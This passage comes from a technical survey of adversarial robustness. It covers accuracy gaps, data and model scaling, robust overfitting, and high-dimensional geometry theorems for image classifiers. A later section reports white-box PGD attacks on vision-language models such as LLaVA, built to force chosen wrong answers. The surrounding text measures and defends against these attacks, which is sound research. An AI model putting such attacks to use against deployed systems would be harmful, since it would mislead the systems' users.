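| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | 20 | 3.50 | 4.04 | 7.71 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 98 | 7.59 | 7.92 | 12.01 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | 30 | 8.52 | 8.52 | 17.88 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 38 | 17.47 | 13.96 | 29.47 |

The third column is the fairest comparison across the whole leaderboard, but 94 of its 184 matches are proxies. When nobody has published an ordinary accuracy for a network's exact architecture, Bunzel uses the accuracy of a related architecture. For example, WideResNet-70-16, a large network common among robust models, is assigned the 95.34% accuracy of the much smaller WideResNet-40-8. Leaving out the proxies narrows the range of average gaps from 3.5–17.5 points to 4.0–14.0. The average gap shrinks on CIFAR-100, where only 10 of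 the 38 models have an exact match, but grows slightly in both CIFAR-10 settings. These changes can't be attributed to the proxies alone, because leaving them out also changes which models are compared.

Even with exact matches, the gaps don't perfectly isolate the effect of adversarial training, because the ordinary accuracies come from published papers and model collections with different training recipes, and about a quarter of the robust CIFAR models used extra data. A few robust models scored up to 0.4 points above their ordinary counterparts, though on CIFAR-10 this happened only when the counterpart was a proxy.

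The best robust models have much higher clean accuracy than the average robust model. The ten most robust ℓ∞ models on CIFAR-10 have a mean clean accuracy of 93.65%, 5.85 points below the best ordinary model. On ImageNet the top ten average 77.94%, 13.06 points below the best ordinary model, though part of that difference comes from architecture. The mean clean accuracy of new robust ImageNet models rose from 60.25% in 2020 to 77.35% in 2024, so the loss in accuracy has shrunk considerably.

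### Combining two classifiers

MixedNUTS, by Bai and colleagues, has a clean accuracy of about 95.2% on CIFAR-10, the closest of any robust model in Bunzel's ℓ∞ comparison to the best ordinary model. It combines a robust classifier with an ordinary one. A simple mixture that adds 60% of the robust classifier's probabilities to 40% of the ordinary one's shows why this can help. Even if an attacker makes the ordinary classifier give a wrong class a probability of 100%, the mixture still picks the right class when the robust classifier's probability for it is more than 0.4/0.6, or about 67 percentage points, above that of any other class. On unaltered images where the robust classifier is wrong by a smaller margin, a confident ordinary classifier can correct it. The mixture works only if the robust classifier tends to be confident when it is right, even under attack, and unsure when it is wrong.

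Another approach, used in *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026), is to draw the training budget at random from a range that includes zero. For a WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10, doubling the weight on unaltered images raised clean accuracy from 94.19% to 94.56% but lowered accuracy at a budget of 8/255 from 48.27% to 46.63%. For a ResNet-18, the same change raised both figures, to 92.77% and 44.85%. As of October 2026, *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) still describes the trade-off as hard to handle.

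Wang (2026), in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, attributes part of the trade-off to a network's last layer, which usually scores each class by a weighted sum of the features that earlier layers compute. Wang compares it with a layer that chooses the class whose centre is nearest to those features. In his analysis, a given change in the features usually alters the weighted sum proportionally more than the distance. This makes the usual layer better at telling similar classes apart but easier to attack. In his test on CIFAR-10, a network with the distance layer, even without adversarial training, stayed accurate under small perturbations that defeated a network with the usual layer.

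The form of the last layer can't be the whole explanation. For features z and a class centre w,

‖z − w‖² = ‖z‖² − 2z·w + ‖w‖²,

and ‖z‖² is the same for every class. Choosing the nearest centre therefore gives the same label as a weighted sum with a suitable constant added for each class. Any difference in robustness has to come from the features that the two networks learn, or from how well the attack works on each. Wang's own defence combines both kinds of layer and includes a discrete step that masks gradients, so he tests it with perturbations made on substitute models as well as with AutoAttack.

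## More data, computation and larger models, from 2018

Yang and colleagues' results on CIFAR-10 showed that adversarially trained networks are far more robust on their training images than on new ones. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) suggested that CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images may be enough for ordinary classification but too few for robust classification. Since then, researchers have raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 to about 74%, mostly with larger networks and many more training images.

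### Why robustness can take more examples

Schmidt and colleagues studied an artificial problem with two equally common classes, y = +1 and y = −1. An example is

x = yθ + σg,

where θ is a fixed vector of length √d, g is random noise with d independent standard normal values, and d is the number of features. The classes therefore have their centres at θ and −θ. The learner doesn't know θ and has to estimate it from labelled examples. The noise level σ is proportional to d^(1/4), so a single feature reveals little about the class when d is large.

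Suppose that d = 10,000, σ = 5 and every entry of θ is either 1 or −1. The simplest classifier uses a single labelled example, multiplied by its label, as its weights. For a new example with y = +1, the score is about 10,000 on average, with a standard deviation of about 2,600. The score almost never falls below zero, so one labelled example is enough for an accuracy above 99.9%.

As in the linear argument of 2014, an attacker with an ℓ∞ budget ε can lower this score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. The weights are mostly noise, with an average absolute value of about 4.1, so at ε = 0.5 the attacker can lower the score by about 20,000 and fool the classifier almost every time. If the learner averages ten examples instead, much of the noise cancels and the average absolute weight falls to about 1.5. The attacker can then lower the score by only about 7,500, and the classifier withstands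 the attack on more than 99% of examples. Noise in the weights does little harm on ordinary inputs because its effects mostly cancel, but an attacker can choose a perturbation that makes them add up.

Schmidt and colleagues proved that averaging a constant times ε²√d examples gives a robust classifier, as long as ε is below a fixed limit. They also proved that no learning method can succeed with fewer than about ε²√d/ln d examples. Ordinary classification needs only one example however large d is, so for a fixed ε the gap between the number of examples needed for robust and ordinary classification grows roughly like √d.

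The proof of the lower bound assumes that the entries of θ are themselves random, drawn from a standard normal distribution. It then goes as follows:

1. After n examples, the learner's best estimate of θ is some vector z. As far as the learner can tell, new examples of one class are scattered around z, and those of the other class are scattered in the same way around −z.
2. The attacker subtracts z from every example of the first class and adds z to every example of the second. Both classes are now scattered around zero.
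3. No classifier can tell them apart, so on average it is wrong at least half the time.
4. The budget allows this attack if no entry of z is larger than ε. A typical entry has size √(n/(σ² + n)), and the largest of d entries is about √(2 ln d) times as big. Since σ² is proportional to √d, the attack stays within the budget until n reaches the order of ε²√d/ln d.

The attacker in this proof needs the training examples but not the classifier. The same perturbation therefore misleads any classifier trained on those examples, so adversarial examples also transfer between classifiers in this problem.

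Here enough data gives both high robust accuracy and high clean accuracy, whereas in Tsipras and colleagues' artificial problem the two were incompatible even with unlimited data. Nobody knows which problem photographs resemble more, but the number of examples needed for robustness clearly depends on the kind of data. Schmidt and colleagues also studied a problem in which every feature is either +1 or −1. A linear classifier again needs many more examples to be robust, but a classifier that first rounds each feature to the nearer of the two values needs only one example, because rounding erases any perturbation smaller than 1. MNIST digits are close to this case. Adding a thresholding layer greatly reduced the number of MNIST images needed for robustness but made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

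To test the idea on photographs, they trained networks on subsets of SVHN, which has more than 600,000 training images. Ordinary accuracy stopped improving with far fewer images than robust accuracy did.

### Robust overfitting

With too little data, a network can overfit. In ordinary deep learning this seldom matters much, and longer training usually improves test accuracy or at least does no harm. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that longer adversarial training can reduce robust accuracy on test images. On CIFAR-10, this accuracy peaked shortly after the first learning-rate cut at epoch 100, then declined while the loss on attacked training images kept falling. They called this robust overfitting and found it on every dataset they tried.

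| Dataset and ℓ∞ budget | Best robust accuracy during training | Robust accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN, 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% |

The simplest remedy is early stopping, which means using the version of the network that performed best during training. Rice and colleagues showed that early stopping accounts for much of the apparent progress after 2017. TRADES had reported a robust error of 43.4% on CIFAR-10, but when Rice and colleagues repeated the experiment and trained to the end, the error was 50.6%. Plain PGD training with early stopping reached 43.2%. They chose the stopping point by test accuracy, which makes the error look slightly lower than it should, but they did the same for their own TRADES run, whose best error was 44.1%.

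They also tried penalising large weights, using smoother learning-rate schedules, masking out patches of the training images and blending pairs of images. None of these did better on its own than early stopping. Only training with additional unlabelled images beat early stopping alone at its best points, though its results fluctuated widely. Changing the size of the network did not prevent the decline either.

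### Adding photographs, then generated images

Unlabelled photographs are much easier to collect than labelled ones. In 2019 Carmon and colleagues trained an ordinary classifier on CIFAR-10, used it to label 500,000 photographs from the web, and then used both sets of images for adversarial training. This makes sense if ordinary classification needs fewer examples than robust classification, because CIFAR-10 can then be enough to train a classifier that labels the web photographs well enough.

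From 2021, several groups replaced the photographs with images from diffusion models. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images, and can then produce new ones by starting from pure noise and removing it in many steps. The table gives RobustBench's figures for accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255.

| Year | Training images added to CIFAR-10's 50,000 | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
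| 2017 | None (Mądry and colleagues) | 44.04% |
| 2019 | 500,000 unlabelled photographs | 59.53% |
| 2021 | 500,000 unlabelled photographs, with a larger network | 66.56% |
| 2021 | 100 million generated images | 66.10% |
| 2023 | 50 million images from a better diffusion model | 70.69% |
| 2023 | The same, with a modified network | 71.07% |
| 2024 | Up to 500 million generated images, with a larger network | 73.71% |

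A network trained with unlabelled photographs scored 15.5 points higher than the 2017 network, and the larger network of 2021 scored another 7.0 points higher. Generated images then worked almost as well as the extra photographs, and the record rose by 4.1 points with a better diffusion model. The modified network added only 0.4 points, and the larger training run of 2024 added another 2.6. These gains don't show the effect of data alone, because the training methods and networks also changed.

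Wu, Song and colleagues (2025) varied only the training data in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*. They used vision transformers, which cut an image into small patches and combine information from all of them at every layer. Each network trained for 1,000 epochs on a different mixture of real CIFAR-10 images and generated images from a pool of 50 million.

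| Share of generated images | Unaltered images | PGD, 40 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 77.16% | 56.85% |
| 50% | 93.28% | 71.29% |
| 90% | 94.40% | 73.77% |
| 100% | 94.41% | 73.56% |

A network trained without any real photographs was therefore about 17 points more robust than one trained only on real photographs. Robust overfitting probably explains part of this difference, because Wu and colleagues trained for 1,000 passes through the same 50,000 images without early stopping.

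Generated images helped on CIFAR-10 even though the diffusion models learned from the same 50,000 photographs. In Schmidt and colleagues' artificial problem, generated examples could not make up for a shortage of real ones, because the lower bound applies to every learning method, including one that first trains an image generator. The gain on CIFAR-10 suggests that ordinary adversarial training had been making poor use of the photographs, and that a lack of information in them was not the main obstacle.

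### Scaling laws for adversarial training

More images help most when the network is large enough to learn from them. The lecture notes *Kernels, Data & Physics* (2023) describe robust training as requiring a lot of both data and parameters, since a network needs more parameters for its output to change slowly with its input. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues measured how robustness depends on the number of parameters and on the number and quality of the images.

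Their unit of cost is one forward pass, in which the network computes its scores for an image. A step of ordinary training costs about three forward passes per image. They used TRADES with ten PGD steps, which cost about 27:

- 20 for the ten PGD steps, each with a forward pass and a gradient with respect to the image
- 1 for the clean image's scores, which the attack needs for comparison
- 2 for the scores of the clean and altered images in the loss
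- 4 for the gradient of this loss with respect to the parameters.

Each training step is thus about nine times as expensive as an ordinary one.

The researchers trained eight WideResNets, a family of convolutional networks, with 6 million to 316 million parameters. The training sets contained 5 million to 100 million generated images of varying quality. They measured quality by the Fréchet inception distance, or FID, which compares statistics of generated images with those of real ones and is zero when the two sets of statistics match. In all they did more than 230 training runs. They then fitted the formula

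loss = A/N^0.24 + B/D^0.23 + E,

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of images, and the loss is the TRADES loss on test images. For perfect images, with an FID of zero, A = 6.69, B = 9.89 and E = 0.48. For worse images E is higher, because it grows in proportion to (1 + FID)^0.16, and B is somewhat lower.

The first two terms shrink slowly as the network and the training set grow. Halving both takes about 18 times as many parameters and 20 times as many images, and therefore about 370 times as much computation. The constant E stays the same however large N and D become.

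They converted loss into accuracy with a straight line fitted to their results, accuracy = 1.2575 − 0.7496 × loss. At E = 0.48 this gives about 90%, the predicted plateau for an unlimited supply of perfect images and an unlimited network. With images from one of the best available generators, whose FID was 1.76, E is about 0.56 and the plateau is only about 84%. (These are accuracies under a 40-step PGD attack, which tend to be about one point higher than under AutoAttack.)

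The formula also partly explained why earlier work was inefficient. The 2023 network with 70.69% robust accuracy had 267 million parameters, too many for the amount of data used to train it. With the same training budget, Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network with 79 million parameters on more images and reached 71.59%. A network trained entirely on generated images reached 71.7%. Their largest network, WideResNet-94-16, had 366 million parameters and was trained on 500 million generated images, 300 million of them distinct, mixed with real CIFAR-10 images at a ratio of seven to one. It correctly classified 93.68% of unaltered images and 73.71% under AutoAttack.

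For this largest network, the formula gives a loss of roughly 0.06 from the limited number of parameters, 0.08 from the limited number of images and 0.56 from the constant. Scaling up with the same generators could therefore gain at most about ten points. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that matching human performance, which they put at about 90%, would take roughly 10³⁰ arithmetic operations even with unlimited CIFAR-10 data. That is about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading processors of 2024, or about 700 million times the computation they used for their best network. They conclude that progress has to come from better training methods and architectures.

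The plateau is much less certain than the trend leading up to it, because it lies about 15 points above the best network they trained and depends on the form of the fitted curve. A second formula, which allows for overfitting caused by poor images, also fitted the results well. Its constant for perfect images is 0.52, which puts the plateau at about 87% under the same conversion. Both formulas also describe WideResNets trained with TRADES, so a different method could have a different limit.

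### Images that no longer show their class

A plateau below 100% would make sense if some altered images no longer showed their original class. To check this, Bartoldson and colleagues examined the 2,629 test images that their best network misclassified after AutoAttack altered them. Three members of the research team classified all of the altered images without a time limit, marking each answer as more or less confident, and then classified the unaltered versions. GPT-4, a language model that accepts images, also classified the altered images.

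The people chose the original label for about 64% of the altered images on average, and GPT-4 did so for 44%. If people correctly classified all 7,371 images that the network got right, their accuracy on the whole altered test set would be 90.46%, close to the predicted plateau.

The researchers counted an altered image as valid if at least two of the four participants gave the original label, or if one gave it with high confidence. Of the 2,629 images, 727 were invalid. About 39% of the invalid images were deceptive, meaning that the network and most of the people chose the same wrong class. The rest were ambiguous and showed no clear object. In one deceptive image, a photograph of a horse had been changed to look like a dog. Even the weaker PGD attack used in training turned the horse into something between a horse and a dog, so adversarial training may sometimes teach a network wrong labels.

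Removing the invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49% and the estimate for people from 90.46% to 96.46%. Some of the rise for people occurs because the rule removes images that people failed on. Of the images that fooled the network, 1,902 (72%) still counted as valid, so invalid images explain only a minority of its failures.

The agreement between the human figure and the plateau could also be a coincidence. Only three colleagues were tested, and they also got more than one in ten of the unaltered images wrong, so some of the pictures were hard to begin with. The attack targeted the network, so 90.46% doesn't measure how well people would do against perturbations designed for them. The figure also applies to only one network, and Gaziv and colleagues found in 2023 that perturbations fool people more often when the attacked network is robust, so the share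 of invalid images may change as networks improve.

### The highest scores now

Bunzel's July 2026 comparison of RobustBench models ranks a MeanSparse version of WideResNet-94-16 first on CIFAR-10, with 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack and 93.6% on unaltered images. But the better-suited attack described earlier lowers its accuracy under attack to 73.10%, which puts it behind Bartoldson and colleagues' original network.

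Wu and colleagues' largest vision transformer scores higher than either, with 74.97% under AutoAttack and 95.76% on unaltered images. Bunzel's comparison doesn't include it, and the AutoAttack figure comes from Wu and colleagues' own test. They used ordinary TRADES training without any added component, so there is less reason to suspect gradient masking than with MeanSparse. The 74.97% is the highest of these networks' CIFAR-10 scores that no stronger attack has yet lowered.

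They reached it by using a larger network and training it for longer. Their smaller transformer scored 71.31% after 2,000 epochs and 72.52% after 6,000. The larger one scored 72.17% after 2,000 epochs and 74.97% after 10,000. The larger transformer also did better than the earlier leaders they compared it with in two other settings.

| Setting | Average of RobustBench models | Earlier leader | Larger vision transformer |
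|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 53.44% | 71.07% | 74.97% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | 76.36% | 84.97% | 86.06% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 32.12% | 42.67% | 44.07% |

On CIFAR-100, which has only a tenth as many images per class as CIFAR-10, even the best of these networks misclassifies more than half the images under attack. On ImageNet, the 30 models in Bunzel's comparison average 46.69% accuracy under attack at the smaller budget of 4/255. The leading ImageNet models on RobustBench reach about 60% and are also transformers.

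### Scale without adversarial training

All these networks trained on altered images. Many widely used vision models are instead accurate because they trained on enormous collections of ordinary images. CLIP, for example, trains an image encoder and a text encoder together so that a picture and its caption get similar lists of numbers. Other models can then use the image encoder for their own tasks.

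Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, compared 36 vision models, including several versions of CLIP, trained on 1.2 million to 22 billion images. They measured how often changing an image that a model had classified correctly made the model misclassify it. A tenfold increase in training data was associated with a fall of 3.2 percentage points in this rate, and a tenfold increase in parameters with a fall of 13.4 points.

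Larger models usually train on more data, so these two figures overlap. When the researchers estimated the two effects together, a tenfold increase in data accounted for only 0.46 points, while a tenfold increase in parameters accounted for 12.5 points. The choice of images seemed to matter more than their number. The most robust model, the largest version of DINOv2, had trained on 142 million carefully selected images and failed 10.3% of the time. Two SigLIP models trained on about 155 times as many images were slightly less robust.

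However, Zimmerli and colleagues put no limit on the size of a change and did not use the models' gradients to choose it. The changes in the study included shifts in colour and contrast, geometric patterns laid over the picture, blur and other corruptions, and artistic renderings of objects. A model can perform well on all of these and still fail in the worst case within a small ε-ball, just as the networks of 2013 coped with random noise but failed on adversarial perturbations.

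Tests with gradient attacks give a much worse picture of models trained only on ordinary images. McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Get Rich or Die Scaling*, compared three versions of LLaVA-v1.5, which connects a CLIP image encoder to a language model so that it can answer questions about pictures:

- The original version had no adversarial training.
- FARE-LLaVA has an encoder that received a short round of adversarial training on ImageNet, at ε = 2/255. For each image x, this fine-tuning minimises the largest value of ‖φ(x + δ) − φ₀(x)‖² that an attacker can reach, where φ₀ is the original encoder and φ the new one. It requires no labels, and the language model can stay as it was.
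- Delta2-LLaVA used adversarial training throughout, at ε = 8/255, both when its encoder learned from web images and when the whole model learned to follow instructions about pictures.

Under the same attack, the original LLaVA correctly answered 0% of a standard set of questions about photographs, FARE-LLaVA 23% and Delta2-LLaVA 61%. CLIP's huge training set did not protect the original model in this test, but even light adversarial fine-tuning helped.

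Language models show a similar pattern. According to *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2025), larger models are not consistently more robust unless they have had explicit safety training, although they need fewer examples to benefit from adversarial training.

### More computation for each answer

Models can also use more computation when they answer, by reasoning at length first. In early 2025 Zaremba and colleagues at OpenAI reported that longer reasoning made language models more resistant to many text attacks. It helped much less against altered images. On Attack-Bard, a set of 200 images perturbed at ε = 16/255 to mislead other models, attacks on OpenAI's o1 succeeded 46% of the time, and still 39% with the longest reasoning tested.

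McDonald and colleagues proposed that extra reasoning helps more when a model's training data resemble the attacked inputs. They asked models to name the object in each Attack-Bard picture, either immediately or after describing the picture and thinking about it. Each cell in the table shows accuracy without reasoning, then with it.

| Model | Unaltered images | Altered images |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5 | 69.5% → 82.0% | 38.0% → 44.5% |
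| FARE-LLaVA | 61.5% → 71.0% | 56.0% → 65.5% |
| Delta2-LLaVA | 62.0% → 72.5% | 62.0% → 73.0% |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-90B | 63.5% → 68.5% | 27.0% → 27.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-VL-72B | 57.0% → 67.5% | 13.0% → 18.0% |

The last two models chose from 1,000 labels and the others from 30, so their scores aren't directly comparable. But each of these large models lost more than half its accuracy on altered images, and reasoning recovered little of it. Only the two adversarially trained models improved by a statistically significant amount on those images.

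A simpler explanation may be that reasoning helped Delta2-LLaVA only because the encoder had already preserved what was in the picture. The perturbations in Attack-Bard barely affected the model, which scored 62.0% on both sets before reasoning, and reasoning then improved its answers by about the same amount on both. The differences between the three LLaVA models are also small, since gains of 6.5 and 11 points on 200 images amount to 13 and 22 images.

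An experiment with a newer reasoning model supports this reading. McDonald and colleagues fine-tuned the image encoder of InternVL 3.5 in the same way as FARE, and found that thousands of words of reasoning significantly raised the model's accuracy on Attack-Bard, but helped little with the original encoder. Shown an altered picture of a weevil, the fine-tuned model mentioned the insect's characteristic snout 28 times while reasoning. The original model mentioned it four times, concluded that the snout was missing and gave the wrong answer.

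They also tested white-box attacks, using PGD to try to make a model give a chosen wrong answer about an object's shape, colour or texture. As a simple form of extra computation, they repeated a true description of the object up to five times in the prompt and instructed the model to trust the text over the picture. The table gives the average number of PGD steps before the attack succeeded, without the description and with five copies of it.

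| Model | ε = 16/255 | ε = 64/255 |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5 | 5.7 → 7.0 | 6.2 → 7.4 |
| FARE-LLaVA | 18.8 → 27.2 | 6.7 → 9.2 |
| Delta2-LLaVA | No success in 100 steps | 25.4 → 63.2 |

The attack was delayed most on the most robust model, as the hypothesis predicts. But the prompt contained the correct answer, which a real user could not supply, and a delayed attack still succeeds. The experiment shows that adversarial training helps a model follow its instructions under attack. It is weaker evidence that extra computation would raise robust accuracy against an attacker who can run more than 100 steps.

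## High-dimensional geometry as an explanation, from 2018

In 2018 several groups proposed that adversarial examples follow from the geometry of spaces with thousands of dimensions, where a classifier that is almost always right can still have an error close to nearly every input. Their theorems are correct, but photographs don't seem to meet the assumptions. A 2026 version of the argument therefore concerns the geometry of the networks instead of the geometry of the data.

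### Why rare errors can be close to everything

In a high-dimensional space, nearly every point lies close to any set that holds more than a tiny share of the probability. Mathematicians call this concentration of measure, and the normal distribution is the simplest example.

Suppose an image is a list of 3,072 independent values, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The length of such an image is almost always close to σ√3072, or about 55σ. Suppose also that a classifier is wrong only when the first value is above 2.33σ. Its errors fill a half-space, the region on one side of a flat boundary, and it is wrong on 1% of images. In a typical image the first value is near zero, so an attacker can cause an error by raising it by about 2.33σ, which is only 4% of the image's length. Raising it by 4.65σ is enough to cause an error on 99% of images.

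No other arrangement of the errors would be better for the defender. According to the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, if the errors hold a share μ of the probability, the share of images within an ℓ2 distance ε of an error is at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(μ) + ε/σ),

where Φ is the same function as in randomised smoothing. Half-spaces meet this bound exactly. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) compares the inequality to an older one about areas in the plane, where discs are the most efficient shapes.

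The formula doesn't depend on the number of dimensions, d. As d increases, the typical distance to an error stays at 2.33σ while the length of an image grows like √d, so the perturbation becomes smaller relative to the image. Reducing the error rate increases this distance surprisingly little. With one error in ten billion images, it is still only 6.4σ.

The formula applies directly to real photographs if the randomness comes from added noise. Suppose a network misclassifies 1% of the copies of a photograph that have Gaussian noise with σ = 0.1. At least half of the noisy copies then lie within 0.23 of an error, a distance less than half of RobustBench's ℓ2 budget for CIFAR-10. This doesn't show that the original is close to an error, because the noisy copies are typically about 5.5 away from it.

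The result also depends on the norm. Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021) extended the inequality to other norms, including ℓ∞, in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*. With independent values, σ = 0.25 and a 1% error rate, at least 37% of images are within ℓ2 distance 0.5 of an error. Under the usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, the guaranteed share is only 1.4%, because all the errors could depend on a single value, which an ℓ∞ attacker can hardly change.

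### Two spheres

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, tested the idea on artificial data. The two classes were points on concentric spheres in 500-dimensional space, with radii of 1 and 1.3. They trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers on 50 million points, and it made no errors on 10 million new points from each sphere.

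They then searched for errors with PGD, returning each point to its own sphere after every step so that its true class could not change. On the inner sphere, the search found errors at an average distance of only 0.18 from a random starting point, whereas the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. With fewer than 100 dimensions, the same attack found no errors.

A simpler network shows how such rare errors arise. It rotates the input to get values z₁, …, z₅₀₀, computes

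α₁z₁² + … + α₅₀₀z₅₀₀²,

and chooses the outer sphere if the result is above 1. It is always right if every α lies between 1/1.3² ≈ 0.59 and 1. After training on a million points, 325 of the 500 values were outside this range, yet Gilmer and colleagues estimated an error rate of only about 10⁻²⁰. A random point spreads its length over all 500 directions, so weights that are too large and too small average out. An attacker can instead shift the point's length towards the directions with the worst weights. With an unlimited supply of new training points, the network learned 500 correct weights and had no adversarial examples.

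Gilmer and colleagues also proved a limit for every classifier on this data. If a classifier is right on a share q of the inner sphere, the average distance from a random point to the nearest error is at most about Φ⁻¹(q)/√d. For an error rate of 1% in 500 dimensions, the limit is 0.10. Doubling the distance would require an error rate of about two in a million. They trained 60 networks, the largest with eight layers and 29 million parameters, and found distances close to the limit whenever the error rate was high enough to measure. These networks could therefore become much more robust only by making fewer errors, since rearranging the same share of errors would barely increase the distance.

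However, the theorem applies only to classifiers that make errors. A classifier that compares the length of the input with 1.15 is always right, and it withstands every perturbation shorter than 0.15. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) also constructs a robust classifier for the two spheres, using the distances between points. A classifier can therefore avoid adversarial examples on this dataset, though standard networks often don't.

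### When no classifier can be robust

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, proved a stronger result that covers classifiers with no errors on unaltered images. They consider images whose values lie between 0 and 1, so that all possible images form a cube with d dimensions. The theorem assumes that:

- the probability density of a class is nowhere more than U times that of uniform noise
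- the classifier gives every image in the cube a label
- it assigns at most half of the cube to the class in question.

Then the share of that class which the classifier gets right under every ℓ2 perturbation of size ε is at most

U · (1 − Φ(√(2π) · ε)).

The proof starts from the images that the classifier assigns to other classes, which fill at least half of the cube. An isoperimetric inequality for the cube shows that at most a share 1 − Φ(√(2π) · ε) of the cube lies farther than ε from these images. Only images in that remaining part are safe, and the probability of drawing one is at most U times the part's volume.

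For example, if a class is spread evenly over half of the cube, U is 2. At most 21% of its images are then safe at ε = 0.5, and at most 1.2% at ε = 1. These bounds are the same for images of any size, although the cube's diagonal has length √d, which is about 55 for CIFAR-10.

The theorem is much weaker for ℓ∞. For perturbations of size 8/255, it guarantees only that about 6% of the same class is vulnerable. No better bound is possible, because a classifier could label images by whether the first value is above 0.5. An attacker could then change the label of only those images whose first value is within 8/255 of 0.5.

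Some of these perturbations may not produce adversarial examples in the usual sense, because Shafahi and colleagues count any change of label, even when the altered image really belongs to another class. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) distinguishes their theorem from others that require the classifier to be wrong about the altered image.

That paper also notes that if U stays bounded as d grows, the share of vulnerable or misclassified images approaches 100%. But U can also grow without bound. For example, if every value in a class of CIFAR-sized images is below 0.5 and the class is otherwise spread evenly, U is 2³⁰⁷². The theorem then guarantees nothing until ε is about 26, which is more than the typical distance between two images of pure noise. Photographs fill even less of the cube, since neighbouring pixels usually have similar values.

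Shafahi and colleagues used enlarged MNIST digits to show that high dimension alone doesn't cause adversarial examples. Replacing each pixel with a b × b block of identical pixels multiplies the number of dimensions by b². They proved that the best possible ℓ2 robustness grows by a factor of exactly b. The image's ℓ2 norm grows by the same factor, so the perturbation stays the same size relative to the image. Tanay and Griffin had found the same pattern with linear classifiers in 2016.

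Shafahi and colleagues then compared digits enlarged to 3,136 pixels with CIFAR-10 images, which have 3,072 values. Networks for CIFAR-10 were far easier to fool, even after adversarial training. They attribute this partly to the greater variety of photographs, which spreads each class over more of the cube and lowers U. They call the question of whether adversarial examples are inevitable "ill-posed", because the answer depends on the data, the norm and the budget.

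### Do photographs behave this way?

Concentration of measure could explain real adversarial examples only if small sets of photographs were close to most other photographs. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a counterexample in MNIST by using a half-space to cut off 1% of the digits, in a direction along which the digits vary a lot. The average distance from a digit to this set was 6.59. An ordinary network had an error rate of 0.7%, but the average distance to its errors was only 1.3. The geometry of MNIST would therefore allow a network with about the same error rate to be several times more robust.

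*Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019) introduced a general way to estimate such limits. The method searches for a set that contains a chosen share of the images but has as few other images as possible within ε of it. If a classifier's errors formed this set, the classifier would be as robust as its error rate allows. For ℓ∞, the 2019 paper searched over combinations of boxes. Prescott and colleagues searched over half-spaces and found much better sets.

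| Dataset and ℓ∞ budget | Share of images in the half-space | Share in it or within ε of it | Same figure from the 2019 search |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 1.25% | 1.75% | 7.24% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 5.22% | 6.28% | 18.13% |
| CIFAR-10, 16/255 | 5.19% | 7.34% | 28.83% |

At the usual budget, a CIFAR-10 classifier with an error rate of about 5% could thus have a robust accuracy of almost 94%, while the best networks reach about 75%. Prescott and colleagues measured each set on images that they hadn't used to find it, so the result is not an artefact of the search. They conclude that concentration is not an important cause of adversarial vulnerability on these datasets.

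The comparison assumes that errors could fall wherever suits the defender best. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) makes the estimate more realistic by also requiring that the errors fall on images people find hard to label, which can only lower the limit. Even if a robust classifier exists, training may not find it.

Human vision already suggested that a robust classifier of photographs exists, as did the wide gaps between classes, to a lesser extent. *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (2023) proves that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class has most of its probability in a small part of the space. If people are such a classifier, natural images must be concentrated in this way, and U must be huge.

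Isoperimetric inequalities are still useful where the data matter less. For example, *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) uses them in its proof for untrained networks. For trained networks, according to the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), the sphere bound probably doesn't explain practical adversarial examples by itself.

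### The law of robustness

Concentration of measure also has consequences for the size of a robust network. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, considered a model with N parameters that fits n training examples in d dimensions. They proved that if it fits noisy labels more closely than the noise level, its Lipschitz constant L must be at least about

√(nd/N).

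This leaves out logarithmic factors and a factor for the noise level. L limits how fast the output can change, as in the 2013 analysis of AlexNet, so a smooth model has a small L. Inputs have length about 1, and labels lie between −1 and 1.

A model with as many parameters as examples can usually fit the labels, but L is then at least about √d, which is 55 for a dataset the size of CIFAR-10. Keeping L near 1 takes about n·d parameters, or 154 million for the same dataset. The theorem assumes that no parameter is extremely large and that the inputs come from a distribution that satisfies an isoperimetric inequality, or from a mixture of such distributions.

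The main idea of the proof is easiest to see with labels that are randomly +1 or −1:

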